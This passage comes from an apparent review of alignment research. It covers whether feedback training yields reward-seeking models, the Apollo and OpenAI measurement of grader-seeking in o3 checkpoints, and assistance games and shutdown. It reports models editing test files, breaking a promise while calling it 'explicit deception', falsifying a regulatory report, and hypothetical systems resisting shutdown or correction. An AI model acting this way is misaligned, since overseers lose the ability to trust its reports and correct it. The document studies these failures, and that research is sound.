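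Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test since. A modest test looks feasible in a simulated shop like the one Liang and colleagues used. The experimenters there know what each product can do and what the assistant told the customer, so they could check whether a learner that models the customer's beliefs recommends products that have the features it promises.

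## Does training on feedback produce a system that pursues the teacher's values or the feedback?

In training most language models, a grader scores each output, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a learned reward model or a program. Nobody writes a goal into the model. It may come to pursue what the teacher wants, whatever the grader scores highly, or something else that happened to earn good scores. These goals all lead to the same output on most training examples, so developers can't tell from a good score which goal the model has.

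### Why mistakes in the feedback matter

The cleaning robot's owner could try asking it where the mess went. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, studies this kind of question using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's cameras will show. To predict well, it may have to keep track of things the cameras miss, such as a thief who has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The developers then train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" by reading the first network's internal activity. They can train it only on questions that people feel able to answer.

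Two different reporters would do well at this. A *direct translator* finds the part of the activity that represents the diamond and reports where the diamond is. A *human simulator* uses the same activity to work out and report what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers wherever people are right. After the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If a scene like that gets into the training data, the person labelling it will write "yes", so training will penalise the translator's correct answer. Perfect labels would remove this penalty but would still give the two reporters equal scores.

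Either the translator or the human simulator could be easier for a network to learn. The translator has to convert the network's concepts into human ones, which is hard if the network represents the world in an unfamiliar way. The simulator has to model how people reason, which is also complicated. Christiano and his co-authors assume the worst case and look for a training method that would produce the translator even then, but they don't find one. Their argument establishes that a network that gives good answers in training could still be a human simulator, but not how often training produces one.

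The forum essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes a similar comparison for a chatbot, in more mechanical detail. In its simplified design, one component proposes a reply and another, the predictor, predicts how the user will respond. A third, the critic, learns to predict reward from the predictor's internal activity, and the chatbot sends replies that the critic scores highly. The critic could learn to give lower scores to replies that differ from what the chatbot believes, which would be a form of honesty. This would probably not be hard to learn. Users react badly to statements they can tell are false, so detecting these differences already helps the predictor.

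But the predictive component also represents what the user believes. A critic that gives lower scores to replies that differ from those beliefs is about as simple as one that scores honesty, and it predicts reward better. The honesty critic wrongly predicts low reward for a lie that the user doesn't notice and high reward for a true statement that the user mistakenly rejects. The critic based on the user's beliefs predicts the reward correctly in both cases.

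Suppose the chatbot knows the answers to 1,000 questions, and the user is right about 950 of them and approves only of replies that match their own view. Honest answers earn approval 950 times, and saying what the user believes earns it 1,000 times. If better tools make the user right about 990 questions, honesty still earns 10 fewer approvals. The essay's general point is that any strategy that also predicts the teacher's mistakes will earn more reward than one that serves the teacher. "Do what the person wants" has the same weakness, because it means doing what the person would like if they knew all the consequences. That is harder to compute than whether they will like the reply, and it predicts reward less well.

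This is a good argument about which strategy scores best, but training may stop before it finds that strategy. The essay's critic also starts from nothing, whereas a language model starts from an enormous amount of human writing, which the essay suggests is a significant reason current models are mostly nice. If a model already answers honestly and wins approval 95 times in 100, it may need a lot more training before the other five cases change it.

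### What a reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to an inference that people often make, from "RL selects for high reward" to "the trained system wants reward". A simple RL algorithm shows what he had in mind. After the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and a reward $R$ arrives, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

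$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes that action, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that would make the action more likely, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The reward determines only how far the weights move along that direction and whether they move forwards or backwards. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or represent it. In Turner's metaphor, reward chisels patterns of thought into the network.

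Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example credited to Turner. A robot might contain a pattern such as "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of the visual field, grab the rubbish", which could earn high rewards for years without the robot representing reward. If the robot then came across a button that delivers reward, this pattern would not make it press the button. The reward maximisers in the formulas discussed earlier do press such buttons because they compute expected reward, whereas a trained network computes only what training has built into it. Turner also argues that a robot that already cares about tidy rooms and understands its own training has a reason to avoid the button, because the updates after a press would make it care less about tidiness.

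So the algorithm alone doesn't imply reward-seeking, but the same update can produce it. If a network sometimes works out what the grader checks and high reward follows, the update strengthens that computation. This can happen in a language model trained on text about RL but not in a cleaning robot that has no concept of a grader, so Turner's argument is more reassuring about the robot.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that the same reasoning supports several rival predictions. A system might pursue reward for its own sake, act on a collection of context-dependent patterns, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and each of these could lead to behaviour that RL reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds goals close to reward, such as wanting strong reinforcement for each individual action instead of high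 reward over the whole episode, or just wanting to be deployed. Pursuing the teacher's values and pursuing the feedback are therefore only two of the possible results.

### Data too noisy to reveal its source

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes a case in which bad data could help. A network has already acquired a simple representation of human values by learning to predict the world, and developers then train it further on data about what people want. The data are only a proxy for values, but they are so noisy that they are also consistent with values. The network can therefore score well by using its existing concept of human values as a stand-in for the proxy. If it never learns how the developers collected the data, training would not push it to model the proxy instead.

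The data have to be good enough to point to values and bad enough to hide the way people collected them. A calculation with invented numbers shows what this window might look like. Suppose the cleaning robot gets ratings of "good" or "bad" based on a photograph, and the log records 40 per cent of them the wrong way round. Three rules compete to explain the ratings:

| Rule | Starting odds | How often it disagrees with "serve the owner's values" |
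|---|---|---|
| "Finish quickly" | 1,000 times likelier than values | Half of all jobs |
| "Serve the owner's values" | – | – |
| "Make the photograph look tidy" | 1,000 times less likely than values | One job in 50, when the mess is hidden |

When two rules disagree about a job, one rating shifts the logarithm of their odds by $0.2\ln 1.5\approx 0.08$ on average towards the rule that is right about the ratings. Cancelling odds of 1,000 to 1 takes a total shift of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, or about 85 such jobs. Values therefore become more probable than "finish quickly" after about 170 ratings, and "make the photograph look tidy" becomes more probable than values after about 4,300. Between those points, the owner's values are the robot's best explanation of the ratings, although the ratings come from photographs. If the log recorded only 1 per cent of ratings wrongly, "make the photograph look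 tidy" would overtake values after about 80 ratings.

More noise lengthens the window, but enough data will always close it. How soon depends heavily on the size of values' head start. If the photograph rule started only a factor of 10 behind values, it would catch up after about 1,400 ratings. A network that predicts people well probably also has a concept of what people say they value, or of what a typical rater would approve of, and these concepts fit the ratings better than values do.

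Wentworth is unsure that the window exists. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. He suggests that training might still work if developers tried many objectives and kept the systems that seemed to do what people want. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming a simple representation of values. Multiplying by the 70 per cent he gave that assumption yields 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall figure of about 10. The failure he most expects is that this process selects for systems that look as if they work, so the proxy problem recurs with the developers as graders.

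### Separating two targets that look the same

None of these arguments establishes what happens in a real training run, and neither does watching a model work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked on this problem with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking insofar as it has some representation of its grader and acts differently depending on its beliefs about what will score well. If the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader produces the same output as one that follows the developer, so neither more training examples of this sort nor a higher score can distinguish them.

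The two models would behave differently if the grader and the developer wanted different things, or if the model believed that they did. Stating the disagreement in the prompt is an unreliable way to tell them apart, because capable models recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model sides with the user because it reasons that graders will reward doing what users want, so its answer is not evidence of whom it serves.

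Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they had a language model write roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that took an invented fact for granted. One set might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, so that it came to believe the invented fact. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never an AI system acting on it, because the model could have copied behaviour it had read about without caring about the grader.

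An early version of the experiment, which changed one belief at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents said that EU law required a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. It may then follow the grader only because it treats the reward as evidence of what users want.

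So the researchers taught two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers some feature and that another authority, such as the users, prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy's output has the feature with frequency $p_1$ and the second copy's with frequency $p_2$, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

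A positive number means the model leans towards the grader. As with the comparisons, the logarithm keeps differences near 0 or 100 per cent from looking smaller than they are. Most of the features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming problems, the method identified the right target every time. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the beliefs about the grader and users changed how often it used one style by 81 percentage points. The version trained to please users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to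 the original model, which already favoured the grader, and to training that hadn't fully worked. That is plausible, but the check was still weakest for a model that serves its users, the kind developers would most like to be able to recognise.

### What happened during o3's training

OpenAI gave the researchers four checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of an RL run for its reasoning model o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint with different pairs of beliefs about coding style, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't involved, as when users disagreed with leadership, the results changed comparatively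 little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a task about promises, but mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

They then tested honesty instead of style. In the task about promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds it can't complete its assignment without the tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse.

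| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it had learned from any documents, so the bottom row does not show a well-behaved model corrupted by documents about a ruthless grader. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition the leadership wanted the task finished, so the model went against the developer's stated wishes by keeping its promise. The model followed what the grader rewards both when it was honest and when it was dishonest.

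In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning states that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then covers how the model's answers are usually graded, ends with a decision to make the promise and use the tool anyway, and includes the line: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The early and late checkpoints differed in the same way on a second task, in which the model avoids trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

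A model that learns to cheat on its tests might also try harder to satisfy graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models by RL on programming tasks in which only passing the tests counted, and both had learned to edit the test files. With this training, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this looks like a broad tendency to satisfy the grader rather than one memorised trick, though the figures come from a single style feature on short programming problems. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that had learned the same cheat, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, which mildly supports the measurement.

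### How far the measurement can be trusted

Contrasting two beliefs still leaves room for an innocent explanation. Because OpenAI builds its own graders, a model could conclude that a grader that rewards finishing the task shows what the company really wants, and that its leaders don't mean what they say about honesty. Employees sometimes reason this way about bonuses and mission statements, and they may still be trying to serve their employer. The transcript about deception is evidence against this explanation, since the model treats the conflict as real, but it is only one transcript. The comparison with users is less open to this explanation because users don't design the grader.

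The model being tested is also slightly different from the one the method is meant to explain, because it has been trained on twenty million tokens of invented documents. That training might change more than two beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models before and after it on a broad range of unrelated tasks. One set of documents may also have been more believable or memorable than the other. This difference could distort any single result, but it can't easily explain why the lean towards the grader grew between checkpoints that learned from the same documents. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, or reasoned at greater length and so recalled them more often, and found neither explanation adequate.

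It is less certain how far the result generalises. The researchers observed the growth in one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so they warn that failing to find reward-seeking in a new model might be due to a poor set-up.

That warning matters for the one replication attempt so far. During a training course, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks with verifiable answers. The effect did not replicate. The recipe may not have suited Olmo, Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or o3 may be unusual. The result is modest evidence against the claim that RL on verifiable tasks always makes a model seek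 reward.

Other evidence doesn't depend on invented documents. The early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in about 30% of transcripts, and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, on tests designed to provoke this behaviour. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. Unspoken reasoning about graders grew during that model's training, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So at least some of its reward depended on thinking about the grader. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only shapes a model from outside, although Turner's account of how such a pattern would develop still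 applies.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model trained on only one kind of programming problem can learn the tricks for that problem without modeling the grader. If it is trained on thousands of kinds of task, it gets little practice with each trick, but working out what the grader wants is useful in all of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to analyse such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and is meant to let researchers test competing explanations of a model's behaviour by measurement. Van der Weij and co-authors confirmed the framework in experiments with several RL pipelines and models.

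A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how variety in training environments could favour reasoning about the grader. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of a local trick by 1.5, but only in the environment where the step takes place, and multiplies the weight of reasoning about the grader by 1.2 in every environment. Each trick starts with a weight of 1, reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 0.001, and training lasts 50 steps.

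| Environments | Steps in each | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of grader-reasoning | Share of grader-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 600 million | 9.1 | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 58 | 9.1 | 14% |
| 25 | 2 | 2.25 | 9.1 | 80% |

Reasoning about the grader starts out a thousand times rarer and grows more slowly per step, but the model practices it in all 50 steps, whichever environment they come from. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in another toy model, where enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start. The variety needed rises as a power of that initial rarity. As a reader's comment on the paper points out, reward-seeking has to transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills. The results in the table also depend heavily on practice in one environment strengthening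 grader-reasoning in the others.

But "do what the user asked" also works in every environment. Training in varied environments favours general strategies over local ones, but that alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over helping the user. The grader's mistakes make the difference, as they did with the human simulator. Where training starts also matters. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine its final solution. A model that has learned from human writing and examples of helpful answers may try to help long before it thinks about a grader.

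Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that helpfulness starts out 100 times more common than grader-reasoning. It also transfers everywhere, but each step multiplies its weight by 1.18 instead of 1.2 because the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing. Helpfulness is still about 43 times more common after 50 steps, and loses its lead only after about 270. If real training works anything like this, people who find current models helpful and people who expect reward-seeking to grow could both be right, about different amounts of RL. The trend across the o3 checkpoints is consistent with this, but also with many other models of training. Helpfulness would keep its lead longer with a better grader, and would never lose it if the grader made no errors.

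### Training aimed at good behaviour

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and developers don't normally release models in that state. Some experiments suggest that training for good behaviour can carry over to new situations. OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that RL on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved results on several alignment tests. OpenAI didn't publish its training data, so for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien made their own and used it to train GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the Apollo experiments. After 100 training steps, the model showed more of the desired traits in subject areas it hadn't trained on. It also did better on general alignment tests and was less likely to misbehave when prompted to play a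 harmful character. The effects on two newer models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

An earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) tested training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. The training significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. The result is harder to interpret because the models also became better at recognising tests, and a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues add that this training carried over significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. They treat this as preliminary support for the worry that a reward-seeking model learns from safety training mainly what graders reward during that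 training.

Both interpretations predict better scores on alignment tests, because a model will do well whether it has come to care about honesty or has learned that graders reward it. The contrastive method is one of the few ways to distinguish them. A researcher could teach GPT-OSS-20B opposed beliefs about its grader and its users, before and after the beneficial training, and see whether the model becomes less sensitive to the grader or only more honest on average.

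The closest evidence comes from finished models that Højmark and colleagues used as a baseline for the cheating experiment. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, still shifted by 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, while Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2. The documents in both cases described an OpenAI grader, which Kimi may not have treated as its own. Its low figure could therefore mean that it responds little to any grader's preferences, or only that it responds little to those of another developer's grader.

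## Does it help if the teacher can keep correcting the learner?

In most of the methods described so far, the teacher gives feedback before the learner acts, so if the learner misreads the feedback, the mistake affects everything it does. If the owner is still there when the robot heads for the cupboard, a shout might stop it. In an assistance game, the learner acts alongside the teacher and keeps treating the teacher's behaviour as evidence. A more ambitious proposal, learning normativity, would also let the teacher correct how the learner interprets that evidence.

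### A shared reward that only the teacher knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each $\theta$ is, but only the human sees the actual one. At each step $t$, both see the state $s_t$ and choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$. They share one objective, to maximise

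$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

This is the simplest kind of assistance game. As with Dewey's value learner, forged ratings don't add to what the robot is maximising.

The human can also plan around what the robot will conclude. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to the person and a staple 0.52. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04, and a robot that expects expert behaviour would then make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot concludes that both kinds are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's conclusion is slightly wrong, but the person ends up about 3 points better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that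 expert demonstrations are generally not the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them, so designers should expect people to depart from them.

The robot can also plan around what it will learn. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that, once the human's way of behaving is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary planning problem in which part of the state, $\theta$, is hidden. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a pile of papers that may be rubbish. If it had to settle on a reward function before starting work, it would bin or keep them based on its best guess. In an assistance game, it can put them in a box, tidy the rest of the floor and ask about them in the evening. As under the full form of Dewey's rule, it asks whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption.

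### When waiting beats acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same idea to study shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to its owner, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner lets it go ahead with probability $\pi(U)$. What it gains by waiting is

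$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

Suppose the plan is to mop a rug. Mopping is worth 5 if the rug is washable and −10 if it isn't. The table gives the expected value of acting and of waiting, depending on how often the owner makes the wrong decision.

| Robot's confidence that the rug is washable | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 5% of the time | Wait, owner wrong 30% of the time |
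|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.50 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.70 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.70 | 3.44 |

A robot loses nothing by waiting for a flawless owner to decide, because that owner stops only the plans that would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such an owner is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the owner is wrong one time in twenty, the robot should wait when it is 80 per cent sure but not when it is 99 per cent sure. Above about 97 per cent, the expected loss from needless vetoes outweighs the expected benefit of preventing ruined rugs. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait, as in the paper's example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

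If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting splits into two parts:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how strongly the owner's decision responds to the real value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The second part is what the robot would lose if the owner overruled it at random. The robot defers only if its uncertainty and the owner's good judgment make up for that loss.

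Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot has to consider the right features of the world. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that irrelevant extra features did little lasting harm in these experiments, because the robot learned to ignore them. If enough relevant features were missing, the robot could disobey in the first round and remain confidently wrong. He would want plain obedience, at least for a long initial period, unless a system's designers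 have probably identified what matters, as with a self-driving car. In that case he would let the system weigh up whether to obey.

### When the learner has nothing left to ask

In the off-switch game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this possibility into the main objection to assistance games. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation.

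Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system with three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between the other two is worth 50 on average, and so is making half of each. If people would achieve 60 after switching the system off, shutdown is the best of these options. But the system could also prevent the shutdown, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and make those, for a value of nearly 100.

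If one of the system's three theories about what people want is true, they get it. If people actually want a world that isn't full of office supplies, the system's questions only help it choose among bad goals. Before it asks anything, the system also has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can foresee that it will learn more later.

The essay considers making the system believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. But the system has a reason to defer to people only if what they do depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. The system would also resist having the rule by which it learns from people replaced, because judged by the old rule, the new one leads to the wrong goal.

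Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that the example assumes its own conclusion, because the system can be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every decent goal a probability of zero. With broad starting beliefs, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if those beliefs excluded people's exact values, a substitute that delivered 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit would probably be far better than what people could achieve alone. He also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning values only moves the problem up a level, comparing the rule to a correct method for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

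Yudkowsky answered that the system stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average to be very far from human values for any learning rule that people currently know how to write. He agreed that a correct rule would be much simpler than a full list of human preferences, but a system with a nearly correct rule still wouldn't let anyone fix the error.

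According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the system could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct. The identifiability results favour Yudkowsky here, since even unlimited feedback can fit several sets of values that call for opposite actions. Broad starting beliefs don't solve this, because data that can't distinguish two hypotheses leave their relative probabilities as the designers set them. Yudkowsky also expects the final estimate to be disastrous, but these results don't establish that. Russell's 99.9 per cent measures benefit to people, so it assumes that any remaining error has little effect on outcomes, which is the point in dispute.

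Filan put a similar objection to Hadfield-Menell on AXRP. Hadfield-Menell answered that a learner never finishes learning if people's values keep changing, though a learner that can influence those changes may be able to rig what it learns. He added that a system wouldn't need an off switch if it had set up its inference correctly and really resolved its uncertainty. He took the results as a sign that building systems that approach perfectly rational maximisers is probably a mistake.

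### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake can stop a value learner from accepting correction. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the owner knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot computes a value of +54 when the risky option is really worth −50 to the owner. In 5 per cent of games, the robot has this error and the risky option is bad, but the robot takes it anyway. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 points per game. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the owner loses on average.

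Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when the risk is bad | Best the owner can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The robot treats a shutdown order as evidence | Ignores the order | Less than 0 |
| The robot has to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The robot has to obey, but can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | Less than 0 |
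| Shutting down earns a large reward | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | 0 |
| Shutting down earns what the robot expected to get by carrying on | Shuts down if avoiding the button costs a little, avoids the button if that brings a small gain | More than 0 in the first case, less than 0 in the second |

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover the faulty robot, because the theorem assumes that the robot reasons from correct beliefs about what the owner wants. The robot may understand the owner's order correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the error is in its formula connecting $\theta$ to reward.

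Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the owner's orders, and defers permanently if the predictions are wrong. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check because it can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same. Whenever the owner orders the good action, the robot counts its prediction as correct, and after the trial period it keeps doing the bad one.

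A designer could fix the first example by adding "my reward function may have the wrong sign" to the robot's hypotheses. But to rule out all such cases, the designer would have to add every mistake that matters. Carey concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He would prefer a small module whose code people can verify, attached to a learner with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could be described within CIRL, but doesn't provide one.

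### Assistants that people can correct

Assistance games also have to be solved before anyone can use them, and until recently researchers had solved only games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

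A standard RL algorithm failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, and it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan.

The researchers also needed simulated people to train the assistants with. After five minutes of building alone, real people had finished 42 per cent of a house. A simulated builder that was approximately noisily rational had finished 96 per cent, and one that imitated recorded human actions had finished 17 per cent. The best simulation combined imitation with planning and finished 44 per cent. Assistants trained with this kind of builder also generally worked best when paired with other kinds of simulated builder.

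| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

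So a learner can treat a correction as evidence about a goal and act on it in a fairly complex setting. The experiment didn't test the harder cases that Yudkowsky and Carey describe. The builders knew exactly what they wanted, the training goals were houses of the same general kind, and the experimenters could compute the reward by counting blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have reasons to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the user. But an assistant trained this way could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

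A wrong model of the person can also make assistance harmful. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. Someone who has never had tea or coffee, for example, may pick one just to try it. Simulated people sometimes did worse with a robot that ignored this learning than with no robot.

Strong starting beliefs can shut out correction too, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, demonstrate with building blocks. A person wants a shape for which the next block has to go at the side. The robot thinks this shape only 20 per cent likely and otherwise expects an L, for which the next block could equally well go at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person is simply building efficiently, a block at the side raises the probability of the right shape to

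$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13.$$

The robot still assigns the L a higher probability and completes it. A block on top would be even stronger evidence for the L, so no move by the person can prevent the mistake.

A robot that expects the person to be teaching instead reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, because that move fits only the L. Since the person put the block at the side, the robot concludes that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning resolves the uncertainty in one step in a special class of games, where each goal can have its own distinguishing move.

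This seems to conflict with *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, which found it safer for a robot to assume it isn't being taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that expecting to be taught makes a robot more responsive, and so easier to steer, even when the assumption is inaccurate. These points can both hold, because such a robot reacts more to deliberate corrections but also to moves the person didn't mean as signals.

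*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens later, without estimating the person's reward.

### Correcting how feedback is read

In all these games, the rule for turning the teacher's behaviour into evidence stays fixed. If the cleaning robot's owner says, "Ignore last month's ratings, I hadn't looked in the cupboard," a robot whose rule covers only star ratings can't reinterpret the earlier ones. In 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for learners that could reinterpret past feedback. Its main example is language. Children learn correct usage from speech that contains mistakes, rules that have exceptions, and corrections that are sometimes wrong. Most learn to speak well even though none of this evidence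 is final.

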